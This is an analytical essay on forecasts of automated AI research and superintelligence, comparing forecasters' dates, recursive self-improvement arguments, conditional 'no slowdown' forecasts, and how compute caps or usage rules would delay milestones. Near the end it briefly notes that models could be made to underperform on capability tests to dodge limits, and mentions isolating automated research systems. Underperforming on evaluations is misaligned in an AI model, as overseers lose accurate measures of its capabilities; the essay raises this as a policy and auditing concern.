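Some of these forecasters disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz are on opposite sides of 50% for 2027 but could be only ten or so points apart. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would also be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. Christiano's estimate of one in three looks lower than most of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI, but he is forecasting AI that is much better than people at almost everything, which is harder to achieve than matching top experts.

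Greenblatt gave a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", a milestone close to TED-AI. He took the term to mean AI that can do virtually all AI research and most other remote white-collar work. He thought such systems were more likely than not within ten years. He later came to expect faster progress, so 6% may not be his current view.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ more, but they agreed that the gap between 20% and more than 50% is not huge and that either probability justifies a serious plan. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years. Together with a median of 2040 for full automation, this makes his forecast strongly right-skewed. The early dates depend on an intelligence explosion, and most of the probability is on much slower paths.

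Surveys of larger groups are harder to use. The 2023 survey of AI academics predates most of the evidence in this debate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Interviews provide less information about dates but more about people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

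Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. People at the companies see progress firsthand, including work that outsiders don't see. However, some participants pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, which also have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too, and one said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being seen as crackpots.

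The study is a poor guide to how common each view is now, because 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and they did so more than a year before METR's report. Some of the milestones participants named have since been reached, on a generous reading. One participant named 40-hour tasks, and GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about that length. Another named a 10x uplift, and Anthropic's staff now report 12x, although the true figure is probably much lower.

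Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, attributes short timelines to the culture of San Francisco's AI companies, where a competitive atmosphere amplifies any concern and already anxious employees now work alongside thousands of AI agents. Lambert adds that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. This is a reason to be careful about treating the mood inside the companies as independent evidence. But Todd's results show that outsiders have recently underestimated AI progress, so insiders aren't necessarily overestimating it.

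### Will the acceleration continue?

Forecasters who accept that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed can still expect different futures. The following table gives a simple example, in which a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index and now gain 30. It shows how long the models would take to gain another 30 or 60 points.

| Pace from now on | 30 points | 60 points |
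| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls back to 15 points a year | 24 months | 48 months |
| Stays at 30 points a year | 12 months | 24 months |
| Starts at 30 and doubles every six months | 7.5 months | 11.5 months |

The further away a milestone is, the more it matters whether the acceleration continues. Compared with a steady pace, continued acceleration brings a milestone 30 points away forward by less than five months, and one 60 points away by more than a year.

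Cotra considers compounding a reasonable default, and naively extrapolating it gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz similarly thinks METR's report suggests that AI will be able to fully take over its own improvement in less than a year.

Naam argues that each round of improvement contributes too little to the next. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the growth equation, a loop that cannot sustain itself has returns to research effort, r, below 1. Naam still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

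Cotra and Naam both think AI may have to keep improving just to hold the pace of progress steady, because new ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether AI's help grows faster than that difficulty. METR's report weakens Naam's argument that no runaway acceleration was visible in September. It does not refute the rest of Naam's case, because AI can double the speed of research for a while even if r is below 1.

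Part of the acceleration may also be hard to repeat. If Anthropic sped up research partly by giving it more chips, as Tadepalli argues, it can do so again only by buying more chips or taking them from other uses. A company that raises research's share of its chips from 20% to 40% doubles its research compute, but two more doublings would take 160% of its chips. A forecaster who attributes much of the current speed to chips should therefore expect less compounding from software alone.

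### Does a superhuman researcher quickly lead to expertise in every field?

The AI Futures Project's numbers leave little time between SAR and TED-AI. A forecaster might give a 55% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance of a TED-AI by then. If a TED-AI can only come after a SAR, these numbers imply a 64% chance that a SAR arriving by the end of 2027 would lead to a TED-AI by the same date. A SAR that arrived in the middle of 2027 would have only six months to lead to a TED-AI.

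Kokotajlo expects many of the limitations of today's AI to disappear soon after it takes over AI research. One is that AI needs much more data than people do to learn the same thing. Once automated researchers fix this, AI could learn quickly from all kinds of experience, including work in fields where it is now weak. A SAR would therefore only have to find better ways for its successors to learn law or medicine, without knowing either field itself.

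Patel makes a similar argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He concedes that GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. Yet it does almost everything better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects AI that is very good at machine learning research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That would be about six times the average pace since GPT-3 came out in 2020, a much larger speedup than METR has measured.

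Patel's best evidence is that methods invented for one purpose have often worked for many others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it also worked well for predicting text and generating images. Companies first developed reasoning models on high-school math and simple coding problems, then applied them more widely. These examples show that learning methods can transfer between fields, but not that a system will become an expert in a new field without good data from it.

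METR's report doesn't settle this question, as Tadepalli points out. People who expect AI to have trouble outside AI research could accept every number in the report without expecting superintelligence any sooner. But the report also gives no reason to think the step will be slow.

AI's current abilities are very uneven, even within software. Greenblatt estimates in a later post for Redwood Research that, compared with METR's suite, the tasks AI can complete half the time are about 20 times longer for software work that is easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter for randomly chosen work inside AI companies. Together these estimates imply a 40- to 60-fold difference between the two kinds of work. An AI that could usually finish a month-long project with a clear test of success might manage typical internal tasks of only three or four hours.

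Erdil doubts the step for a different reason. His main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is over whether a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data could support a long series of software improvements. Automated researchers might make large gains at first, then run out of easy ones well before they had compressed ten years of progress into six months. In that case, a TED-AI could still take years even if a SAR arrived on time.

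### Do data and experiments from outside AI research hold things up?

Fast progress also depends on measuring improvement. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into metrics that a model cannot game. As with research judgment, it is hard to test or train a model on whether a legal strategy is wise or a manager has handled a conflict well.

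Patel replies that AI research has good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open math problems it solves. A new learning method that does well on several of these is likely to help in other fields too. But a general measure can improve while a particular skill lags, as in Patel's example of GPT-6 and video editing. Wu doubts that progress on the measures will translate into the skills people use at work.

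The second part of the dispute is about where better training data come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which had improved pretraining more. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Data explained more of the improvement than design did, but the datasets had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter existing text and generate synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so automated researchers might be able to do both too.

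This is useful evidence against the claim that progress on data needs a specialist in every field. The study covers only public pretraining datasets, though. Filtering can find good explanations of tax law in a large collection of web pages, but it can't recover a law firm's unwritten judgment about which arguments persuade a particular court. Companies may need experts to supply or grade that kind of knowledge. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that AI labs have far less expertise in every other field than in AI, which gives them a strong incentive to work with outsiders.

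Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was checking ideas, since AI can already generate plenty of them. If they are right, AI's poor judgment of ideas could delay a SAR as well as a TED-AI.

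How much outside data matters also depends on the milestone. A TED-AI only has to do remote work, so it would need to learn a lot about how people do their jobs but would not need years of biology experiments. An AI that cures many diseases or builds factories would depend more on experiments in the physical world. Christiano nevertheless argues that a system trained entirely in a data center could become so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it, partly because it would be good at learning from real-world experience afterward.

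### Which premise moves the date most

For a near-term deadline, the premises matter about equally. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI research becomes fully automated before 2029, an 80% chance that automated research then speeds up enough, and an 80% chance that the gains spread to other fields in time. If each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all three is 51%. Cutting any one of the 80% figures to 40% lowers the total to about 26%, a drop roughly as large as the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts.

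Some premises move the median much more than others. Across the AI Futures Project's methods, different assumptions about the current pace and how it will continue move the date of a SAR by about 16 months, from February 2027 to mid-2028. Rejecting METR's evidence entirely makes a larger difference. Kokotajlo's August forecast would then give a 50% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028, and the simpler model that Kwa published for METR in February 2026 gives about 2032 for 99% automation of AI research.

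The forecast date can shift by more than a decade depending on what happens after AI research is automated. If each software improvement speeds up the next and the gains carry over to other fields, a TED-AI could follow a SAR within months. If that feedback fades, further progress has to wait for more chips, new data and research that takes longer. Erdil's median of 2040 reflects this kind of path. Part of the gap may come from his choice of milestone, since full automation could include physical jobs that a TED-AI doesn't need to do. Even so, the gap is much larger than the spread of dates for a SAR.

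The best evidence therefore concerns the premise that matters less for the median. METR can compare Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, but nobody can yet observe what a SAR does. Another report of fast AI research would move the forecast date of a SAR earlier, but Erdil would learn little from it about whether the gains will last. Better evidence on that question would be a model that quickly became an expert in a field with little training data and few checkable answers, or a long run of software gains at a company whose stock of chips had barely grown.

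## What "assuming no slowdown" means

The AI Futures Project's November forecast, in which a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) probably arrives in 2027, applies only if nobody slows AI development down much. Whether anybody will is a question about politics and company strategy, and forecasters can either leave it out or try to answer it. People often confuse three kinds of forecast that treat it differently:

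- The feasible-speed date is when a milestone arrives if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It leaves out every deliberate slowdown, even a small one.
- The no-slowdown date is when the milestone arrives if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Minor delays, such as a few weeks of extra safety testing, can still happen.
- The overall date is when the forecaster expects the milestone to arrive in reality, all things considered. It allows for every slowdown that might happen, in proportion to its probability.

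A forecaster's feasible-speed date should normally be the earliest and their overall date the latest. The gap between them depends on how likely a slowdown is and how much delay it would cause.

By "as fast as is technically feasible", the AI Futures Project means that companies go as fast as their resources allow, without anyone choosing to hold back. The phrase doesn't imply a crash program in which governments spend all they can on AI, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and human labor to slow.

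### Forecasters who had not agreed on the question

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters weren't all forecasting the same thing. That month, the group admitted it had not made clear whether its dates were for when milestones would actually appear or for when they would appear at the fastest feasible speed. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasters adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they hadn't thought much about it, and some explicitly assumed there would be none.

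The group decided to make all its later forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. It considered this more informative than trying to account for how likely various levels of slowdown are.

This makes the group's older dates harder to compare with its newer ones. A forecaster who stopped allowing for slowdowns would publish an earlier date even without learning anything new about AI. The admission doesn't list which forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, so readers can't correct the older figures.

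The group adds to the confusion by calling its hand-adjusted forecasts "all-things-considered". The August adjustments did not account for the chance of a slowdown, so these are feasible-speed dates.

In November, Lifland and colleagues changed the wording to "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, takes this to mean no more pacing (deliberate slowing of AI development) than in the recent past. That is a slightly weaker condition than the one from August, because companies have already paced themselves a little. Some members of the Swift Centre forecasting panel that Oscar describes thought existing measures might already have locked in a month of delay. If they are right, the no-slowdown date is about a month later than the feasible-speed date.

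Other forecasters word the condition differently. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions", a strict condition. Mowshowitz says "if we do nothing to slow down" when he discusses the end of 2028, but states no condition when he gives a just under 50% chance of a SAR in 2027. If his 2027 estimate allows for a slowdown, he may not disagree with the AI Futures Project about that year.

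### Which events count as a slowdown

An overall forecast has to allow for anything that could delay AI. The two conditional forecasts leave out some events, and it is not always clear which ones.

| Event | As fast as is technically feasible | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chip shortage | Allowed for | Allowed for |
| A year-long pause that companies agree on voluntarily | Left out | Left out |
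| A safety law that delays a release by a month | Left out | Allowed for |
| New export controls on chips | Depends on whom they slow | Depends on whom they slow |
| A war that cuts off the supply of chips | Allowed for | Allowed for |

In a chip shortage, companies would use more chips if they could get them, so nobody is choosing to slow down. A forecaster who expects a shortage should therefore give a later date in all three kinds of forecast.

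A voluntary pause is a deliberate slowdown even though no government is involved. Smaller voluntary measures are harder to classify, because their length is a poor guide to how much they delay a milestone. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has committed the company to trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that keeping this up throughout takeoff would delay a SAR by about two weeks. He estimates that a six-week delay to one pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, while the waiting period keeps each new model from helping with research.

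For the same reason, a law that delays a release by a month may hardly affect the date of a SAR. A SAR depends on what AI can do inside the company, which could keep using the unreleased model. A law that also banned internal use would slow the feedback loop with every new model. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of this kind, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that it would delay a SAR by about two months, and people would disagree about whether that is substantial.

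Export controls, such as US limits on selling advanced chips to China, deliberately slow AI development in the countries they target. But the milestones measure the leading company's progress. If that company is American, the controls might not delay it, and could help it by leaving more chips for American buyers. Existing controls have already influenced the trends that forecasters extrapolate, so only new ones could count as a further slowdown.

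A war could cut off the supply of chips without anyone intending to slow AI down, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown should still include that risk. It is less clear whether the forecast should include an attack on a rival's data centers to stop its AI project, because the attacker would be slowing AI deliberately but the developer would not have chosen to go slower. War could also speed AI up by increasing military spending on it.

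These cases matter because a forecaster whose predicted date turns out wrong could blame an event that may or may not count as a slowdown. A stricter condition would set a threshold, such as calling measures substantial if together they delay the milestone by more than three months, and would name someone to judge whether it was met.

### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

The following formula turns a no-slowdown forecast into an overall one. Each "date" term is the probability that the milestone arrives by a chosen date.

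overall probability = P(slowdown) × P(date if slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(date if none)

As an example with invented figures, suppose the probability of a slowdown is 30%, and the probability of an intelligence explosion by the chosen date is 5% if there is a slowdown and 50% if there isn't.

0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.015 + 0.35 = 36.5%

The chosen date is the median of the no-slowdown forecast, so the chance of an explosion by then is 50% if governments don't enforce a slowdown. The overall chance, which allows for slowdowns, is 36.5%, so the explosion will probably come later or not at all. Two forecasters who publish 50% and 36.5% might therefore agree about everything, if one is reporting the no-slowdown figure and the other the overall figure.

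The overall probability depends on the strength of the slowdown as well as its likelihood. If the slowdown only reduced the chance of an explosion by the date from 50% to 40%, the overall probability would be 47%. If it ruled out an explosion by then, the figure would be 35%.

Slowdowns could be brief or long, and the calculation needs a separate term for each length. If there is a 70% chance of no slowdown, a 20% chance of a brief one and a 10% chance of a long one, and the chances of an explosion by the date in those cases are 50%, 40% and 2%, the total is about 43%. Each additional length requires two more guesses, how likely that slowdown is and how likely an explosion would be if it happened. These depend on politics at least as much as on AI. The AI Futures Project chose not to make these guesses, and one of its readers suggested pairing its updates with similar ones from a group that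 forecasts policy.

Oscar has tried something close to this. For each of the group's forecasters, Oscar shifted the August distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) to match the November figures, then added a random delay drawn from the Swift Centre panel's combined forecast. The AI Futures Project has not endorsed the results. The method assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly, and the results can change a lot if that is wrong.

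### Observing no slowdown and assuming one away

Governments may be more likely to step in when AI is progressing fast. Suppose, again with invented figures, half of all possible worlds are fast, with a 90% chance of an explosion by the chosen date, and half are slow, with a 10% chance. Governments enforce a slowdown in 50% of the fast worlds and 10% of the slow ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 such worlds.

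| | Fast worlds | Slow worlds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All worlds | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Worlds with a slowdown | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Worlds without a slowdown | 250 | 450 | 700 |
| Explosions in the worlds without a slowdown | 225 | 45 | 270 |
| Explosions if no world had a slowdown | 450 | 50 | 500 |

Of the 700 worlds without a slowdown, 270 (about 39%) have an explosion by the date. If no world had a slowdown, 500 of the 1,000 (50%) would have an explosion by then.

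The figures differ because slowdowns occur in half of the fast worlds but only a tenth of the slow ones, so 64% of the worlds without a slowdown are slow. Someone who sees the date approach without any government stepping in should therefore conclude that AI is probably progressing slowly. Merely assuming that governments won't step in provides no evidence about the speed of AI progress, so someone who does this should still consider fast and slow worlds equally likely.

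The 39% (38.6% before rounding) is the correct figure to use in the formula for the overall probability. Slowdowns happen in 30% of these worlds, as in the earlier example. If the chance of an explosion after a slowdown is 5%, the overall probability is 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 38.6%, or 28.5%. Using the 50% instead gives 36.5%, which is 8 points too high.

The AI Futures Model simulates AI progress with no slowdown in any of its histories, so its results correspond to the 50%. Combining them with a separate estimate of the chance of a slowdown, as Oscar did, gives the right answer only if slowdowns are equally likely in fast and slow worlds. Otherwise, the reader has to combine the figures separately for fast and slow worlds, then average the results. In this example, the overall chance is 47.5% in fast worlds and 9.5% in slow ones, which average to 28.5%.

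The bias could also go the other way. Oscar points out that fast progress makes pacing more important but leaves governments less time to pass laws, and expects the lack of time to matter more. The Swift Centre panelists who thought government-mandated pacing less likely also tended to have the shortest timelines. If governments intervened in only 10% of fast worlds and 50% of slow ones, 61% of the worlds without a slowdown would have an explosion by the date, and the overall probability would be 44.5%.

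So a no-slowdown forecast of 50% and a 30% chance of a slowdown could give an overall probability of either 28.5% or 44.5%. No government has enforced a slowdown of this kind, so there are no past cases to help estimate which pattern is more realistic.

Forecasts of AI risk have the same problem. One could estimate the total risk by combining the risk with major pacing and the risk without it. Oscar thinks this estimate would be too pessimistic if the risk without pacing were calculated by assuming that no pacing happens. More dangerous worlds are more likely to have a serious incident that leads to pacing, so the worlds that never get pacing are somewhat safer than that calculation implies.

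### Conditional prediction markets

Researchers who study prediction markets have dealt with the same distinction for years. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, the organizers also cancel all trades and refund the traders if a stated condition isn't met.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an intelligence explosion happens by the chosen date, and the organizers cancel it if a government enforces a slowdown. In the example above, traders should pay about 39 cents, because the contract only counts in the 700 worlds without a slowdown. Statisticians write this 39% as P(A | B), the probability of an explosion by that date (A) given that one observes no slowdown (B). The 50% is P(A | do(B)), the probability of an explosion by that date if someone prevents a slowdown.

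Anders_H's 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the general point with the example of a bet on whether someone would attack the US with nuclear weapons if a particular candidate became president. The price of the bet would not show how much the candidate affected the risk, because whatever helped the candidate win might also make an attack more likely. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, a conditional market will show that emissions are more likely to rise with the treaty than without it.

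A weak slowdown could produce the same illusion. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of an explosion from 90% to 80% in fast worlds and from 10% to 5% in slow ones. An explosion then happens by the date in 68% of the worlds with a slowdown and 39% of those without one. Conditional markets would make it look as if the slowdown had sped AI up, though it lowers the chance of an explosion in both fast and slow worlds.

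A government's decision can also reveal what the government knows. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later essay by Dynomight, quotes a 2013 warning by the economist Robin Hanson that such prices can be seriously distorted when decision makers know things that traders don't. This could easily happen with AI. An official might enforce a slowdown because of a company's unpublished results, and traders would then treat the slowdown as a sign that AI was further along than they had thought.

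Making the decision at random would solve the problem, but no government is likely to decide on an AI slowdown that way. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a rule that always picks the action with the best forecast doesn't always reward honest predictions, but a random rule can, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, a coin toss decides what to do and the bets count. Otherwise, the bets don't count.

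For elections, Hanson has suggested a more practical substitute, which is to count the bets only if the vote is almost tied, so the result is close to random. Forecasters could do the same for a slowdown law that passes or fails by a vote or two. The test would be imperfect, because a narrowly passed law might be easier to repeal or evade than a popular one.

Another option is to run separate markets for fast and slow AI progress, distinguished, for example, by whether the best score on a capabilities index is above some level when the government decides. In the worked example, these markets would give 90% and 10%, and averaging them, weighted by how common fast and slow worlds are, gives the correct 50%. But speed might not be the only factor that affects both the decision and the date. Dynomight dislikes this approach because traders and organizers would have to control for every such factor.

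Hanson rejects the criticism in Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. He argued that prices will converge on whichever version of the probability wins bets, and that decision makers should use that version too. That is reasonable advice for a bystander, who should use the 39% to know what to expect if no slowdown occurs. But a government deciding whether to enforce a slowdown needs to know what its decision would change. In the worked example, not enforcing a slowdown anywhere would leave a 50% chance of an explosion, so a government that used the 39% would underestimate the risk of doing nothing.

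### The case for conditional forecasts

The best reason to publish no-slowdown forecasts is that they are useful to governments. An overall forecast includes a guess about what governments will do. If forecasters were confident that governments would prevent an intelligence explosion, they would publish a low overall probability, and officials might then conclude that they didn't need to act.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that decision makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how decisions affect outcomes. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. The report therefore recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under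 different investment or diplomatic scenarios. By this standard, an official needs both a no-slowdown forecast and a forecast with a slowdown to compare it to.

A conditional forecast also lets people specialize. Someone who understands AI research may know little about Congress or the Chinese government, so their overall forecast would mix a good estimate with a poor one. If they publish only the conditional forecast, readers can combine it with their own views on politics, as long as they allow for the fact that the chance of a slowdown may depend on how fast AI would otherwise progress.

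### The case against

People planning for what will actually happen need an overall forecast. Oscar gives the example of someone who puts the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 at about 20% without pacing and about 40% once pacing is included. Work that is useful only if there is that much time becomes about twice as valuable, so someone relying on a no-slowdown forecast would undervalue it.

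A no-slowdown forecast also becomes less relevant as slowdowns become more likely. If the probability of a slowdown reached 90%, the forecast would have only a 10% chance of applying. It would also be harder to make, since forecasters would have to use data from companies that were holding back to estimate how fast AI could progress.

Conditional forecasts are harder to check. If a substantial slowdown happens, nobody can find out whether the no-slowdown date was right. Even if none happens, the result may be misleading. In the worked example, a forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance of an explosion by the date, but it happens by then in only 39% of the worlds where anyone can check, so the forecaster may look overconfident.

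Readers may also miss or forget the condition, and headlines often leave it out. Publishing the no-slowdown date next to one that accounts for possible slowdowns would reduce this risk, even if the second date were a rough estimate.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A prediction can change the event it is about. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls such predictions "performative" and gives the example of voters who respond to predictions about an election. Sarma and colleagues list this effect among the limitations of current methods for forecasting advanced AI.

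A forecast of an early intelligence explosion could frighten governments into preventing it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* that they aimed for predictive accuracy, but also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer toward positive futures. In July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), members of the group went further and proposed that the US and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. The November forecast appeared with a call for an industry-wide pause. If governments and companies followed this advice, the forecast's assumption of no slowdown would no longer hold.

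Publishing an overall forecast can make it wrong, because governments may respond to it. Suppose the chance that governments enforce a slowdown equals the published probability of an explosion by the date. As before, the chance of an explosion by then is 5% with a slowdown and 50% without. If forecasters publish 50%, the true probability falls to 27.5%. If they publish 20%, it rises to 41%. The forecast matches the true probability only if it is about 34.5%.

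Sometimes no published forecast can be correct. Suppose the probability of an intelligence explosion is 5% if governments step in and 50% if they don't, and they step in only when the published forecast is 35% or higher. Any forecast of at least 35% is then too high, because the true probability becomes 5%, and any lower forecast is too low, because the true probability is 50%.

The no-slowdown forecast avoids this problem because it only describes what happens if governments don't impose a slowdown, so it stays at 50% however they react to it. If they did impose one, the forecast would be untested rather than wrong. Many people would probably still treat the lack of an explosion as a failed prediction, which could make them less willing to listen to the next warning.

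Publishing a forecast can affect its accuracy even when the forecast assumes no slowdown. After seeing an early date, investors could pay for more chips, or a government might decide that it has to reach an intelligence explosion before its rivals. AI would then progress faster than the forecasters had expected.

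## How much an enforced slowdown would delay the date

An overall forecast also requires an estimate of how much a government-enforced slowdown would delay an intelligence explosion. The delay depends on how much the rules slow progress, how long they last, and how much of the lost progress companies make up afterward.

In the simplest case, a rule holds progress to a fixed fraction of its normal pace. At 80% of that pace, 12 months of progress takes 15 months (12/0.8). This holds even if AI is speeding up its own development, because the rule stretches every stage by the same factor. A takeoff that would have lasted four months therefore lasts five, so such a rule adds little time to a fast takeoff.

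The delay also depends on when the rule takes effect. Suppose companies are 12 months away from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the same rule starts after nine months. It then slows only the last three months of progress, so it delays the SAR by about three weeks.

### Caps on computing power

Many proposals start with computing power because governments can find and count chips far more easily than ideas. Companies use chips to train their main models, run their researchers' experiments and, increasingly, run the AI systems that do research. A government could cap any of these uses.

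Greenblatt's model for Redwood Research, which converts uplift into overall progress, can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of a cap. Tadepalli used it to find that doubling research compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If every doubling had the same effect, halving research compute would slow progress to 81% of its previous pace (1/1.24), and a tenfold cut would slow it to 49%.

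Greenblatt's own formula gives 82% and 57%. The tenfold cut has less effect there because it slows only software, which accounts for two thirds of progress in the model, while training compute keeps growing. The table uses the original formula and caps training compute at today's level.

| Rule | Share of normal pace | Time for 12 months of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute halved | 82% | 15 months |
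| Training compute frozen | 67% | 18 months |
| Research compute cut tenfold | 57% | 21 months |
| Training compute frozen and research compute cut tenfold | 24% | 51 months |

The formula's exponent for research compute, 0.45, is a guess. Greenblatt finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A tenfold cut leaves 67% of the pace if the exponent is 0.3 and 47% if it is 0.7. He thinks the formula could fail for changes of more than about 30-fold.

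The formula also describes only the pace right after a cut. Slower research uses up the easy ideas more slowly, so research would later regain some of the lost speed. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier training runs, a deep cut could slow research much more than the formula implies.

A fixed cap on computing power holds companies further below their planned level each year, because they would otherwise have kept adding chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. If a company on that trend had to freeze its research compute, it would have 27% of what it had planned after one year and 7% after two. Overall progress would fall to about 71% of its normal pace after one year and 54% after two.

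Freezing the chips used for training would delay an intelligence explosion but not rule it out, since a software-driven explosion doesn't need more chips. If the returns to research effort are high enough, the freeze only makes companies start the explosion from a weaker position.

Compute caps would slow progress more once AI does the research, because automated researchers need chips too. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same ratio applies to cuts, a tenfold reduction in compute would slow progress to about 20% of its original pace, compared with 57% in Greenblatt's model of a lab where people still do much of the work.

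### Rules on how companies divide their chips

A government could regulate how companies use their chips without limiting the total number of chips. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute for serving customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25%, or maybe 50%.

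Both figures are reasonable. For a 2.5-fold cut, from half to a fifth, Greenblatt's formula gives a slowdown of about 22%, and the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb for automated research gives about 47%. The slowdown could therefore start at the mild end of Kokotajlo's range and move toward the strong end as AI takes over more of the research.

*How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project wrote in about a week that summer, goes further. Among other US regulations, it proposes requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. If a company used this compute to improve its models instead, its competitors could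 use the research for free.

Some safety research would still make AI more capable. The project assumes it would help as much as another 5% of compute, for an effective total of 10%. That is a fivefold cut from the half that Kokotajlo thinks companies use now. By the project's rule of thumb, research would run at about a third of its normal speed, and a takeoff that would have taken 18 months would take about four and a half years. This assumes the restriction stays in force the whole time, which the project doesn't expect of a purely American measure.

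The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time companies reach an Automated Coder (AC). A rule that starts then would delay only the milestones after the AC. Starting sooner would delay the AC but add less time to takeoff. The group thinks extra time is more valuable during takeoff, because more capable AI can help with safety research.

### Conditions on using AI for research

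Instead of limiting chips, a government could limit how much AI helps to build its successors. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.

The effect today would be moderate. The group's November forecast assumes that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and one version of it assumes a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. Under a nine-month rule, companies would be working with models from about February, which presumably helped no more than those of May. The factor would then drop from 1.7 to at most 1.2, slowing progress by at least about 30%.

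The rule would slow a fast takeoff much more. Suppose that, at full speed, four models in a row each do most of the work of building the next, and each step takes two months, for a total of eight months. If every model has to wait nine months before it can start on its successor, the sequence takes 44 months. In practice it would take less, since older models and people would keep making progress during the wait.

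This makes the rule attractive to people with different views about takeoff. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development much should expect the rule to cause little delay, and someone who expects a fast takeoff should expect it to add a lot of time. Companies would also release models to the public before using them for research, so outsiders would see each model's abilities earlier than they do now.

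This rule would be harder to enforce than a compute rule, because auditors would have to decide whether a given use of a model counts as AI research. A reader of the AI Futures Project pointed out that companies often keep improving a model after its main training run, so it is unclear when the nine months begin. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up during the wait without enough real-world experience of how the newer models behave.

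### Limits on capability gains and on risk

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. Such a limit applies to capabilities directly, so it works whether progress comes from chips, people or AI.

If a government limits progress on a capabilities index to 15 points a year, a milestone 30 points away arrives after 24 months at the earliest. That is 12 months later than if progress had stayed at 30 points a year, and 16.5 months later than if it had started at 30 points a year and doubled in speed every six months.

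This depends on measuring capabilities well, which is getting harder. Companies would also have reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the companies' records for signs of cheating.

Chan and colleagues list other options without estimating how much time each would gain. Governments could require safety measures before a company continues developing or deploying a model, prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers, and make companies run some automated research systems on isolated networks. They recommend preparing these powers in advance, because an explosion would move too fast for normal lawmaking.

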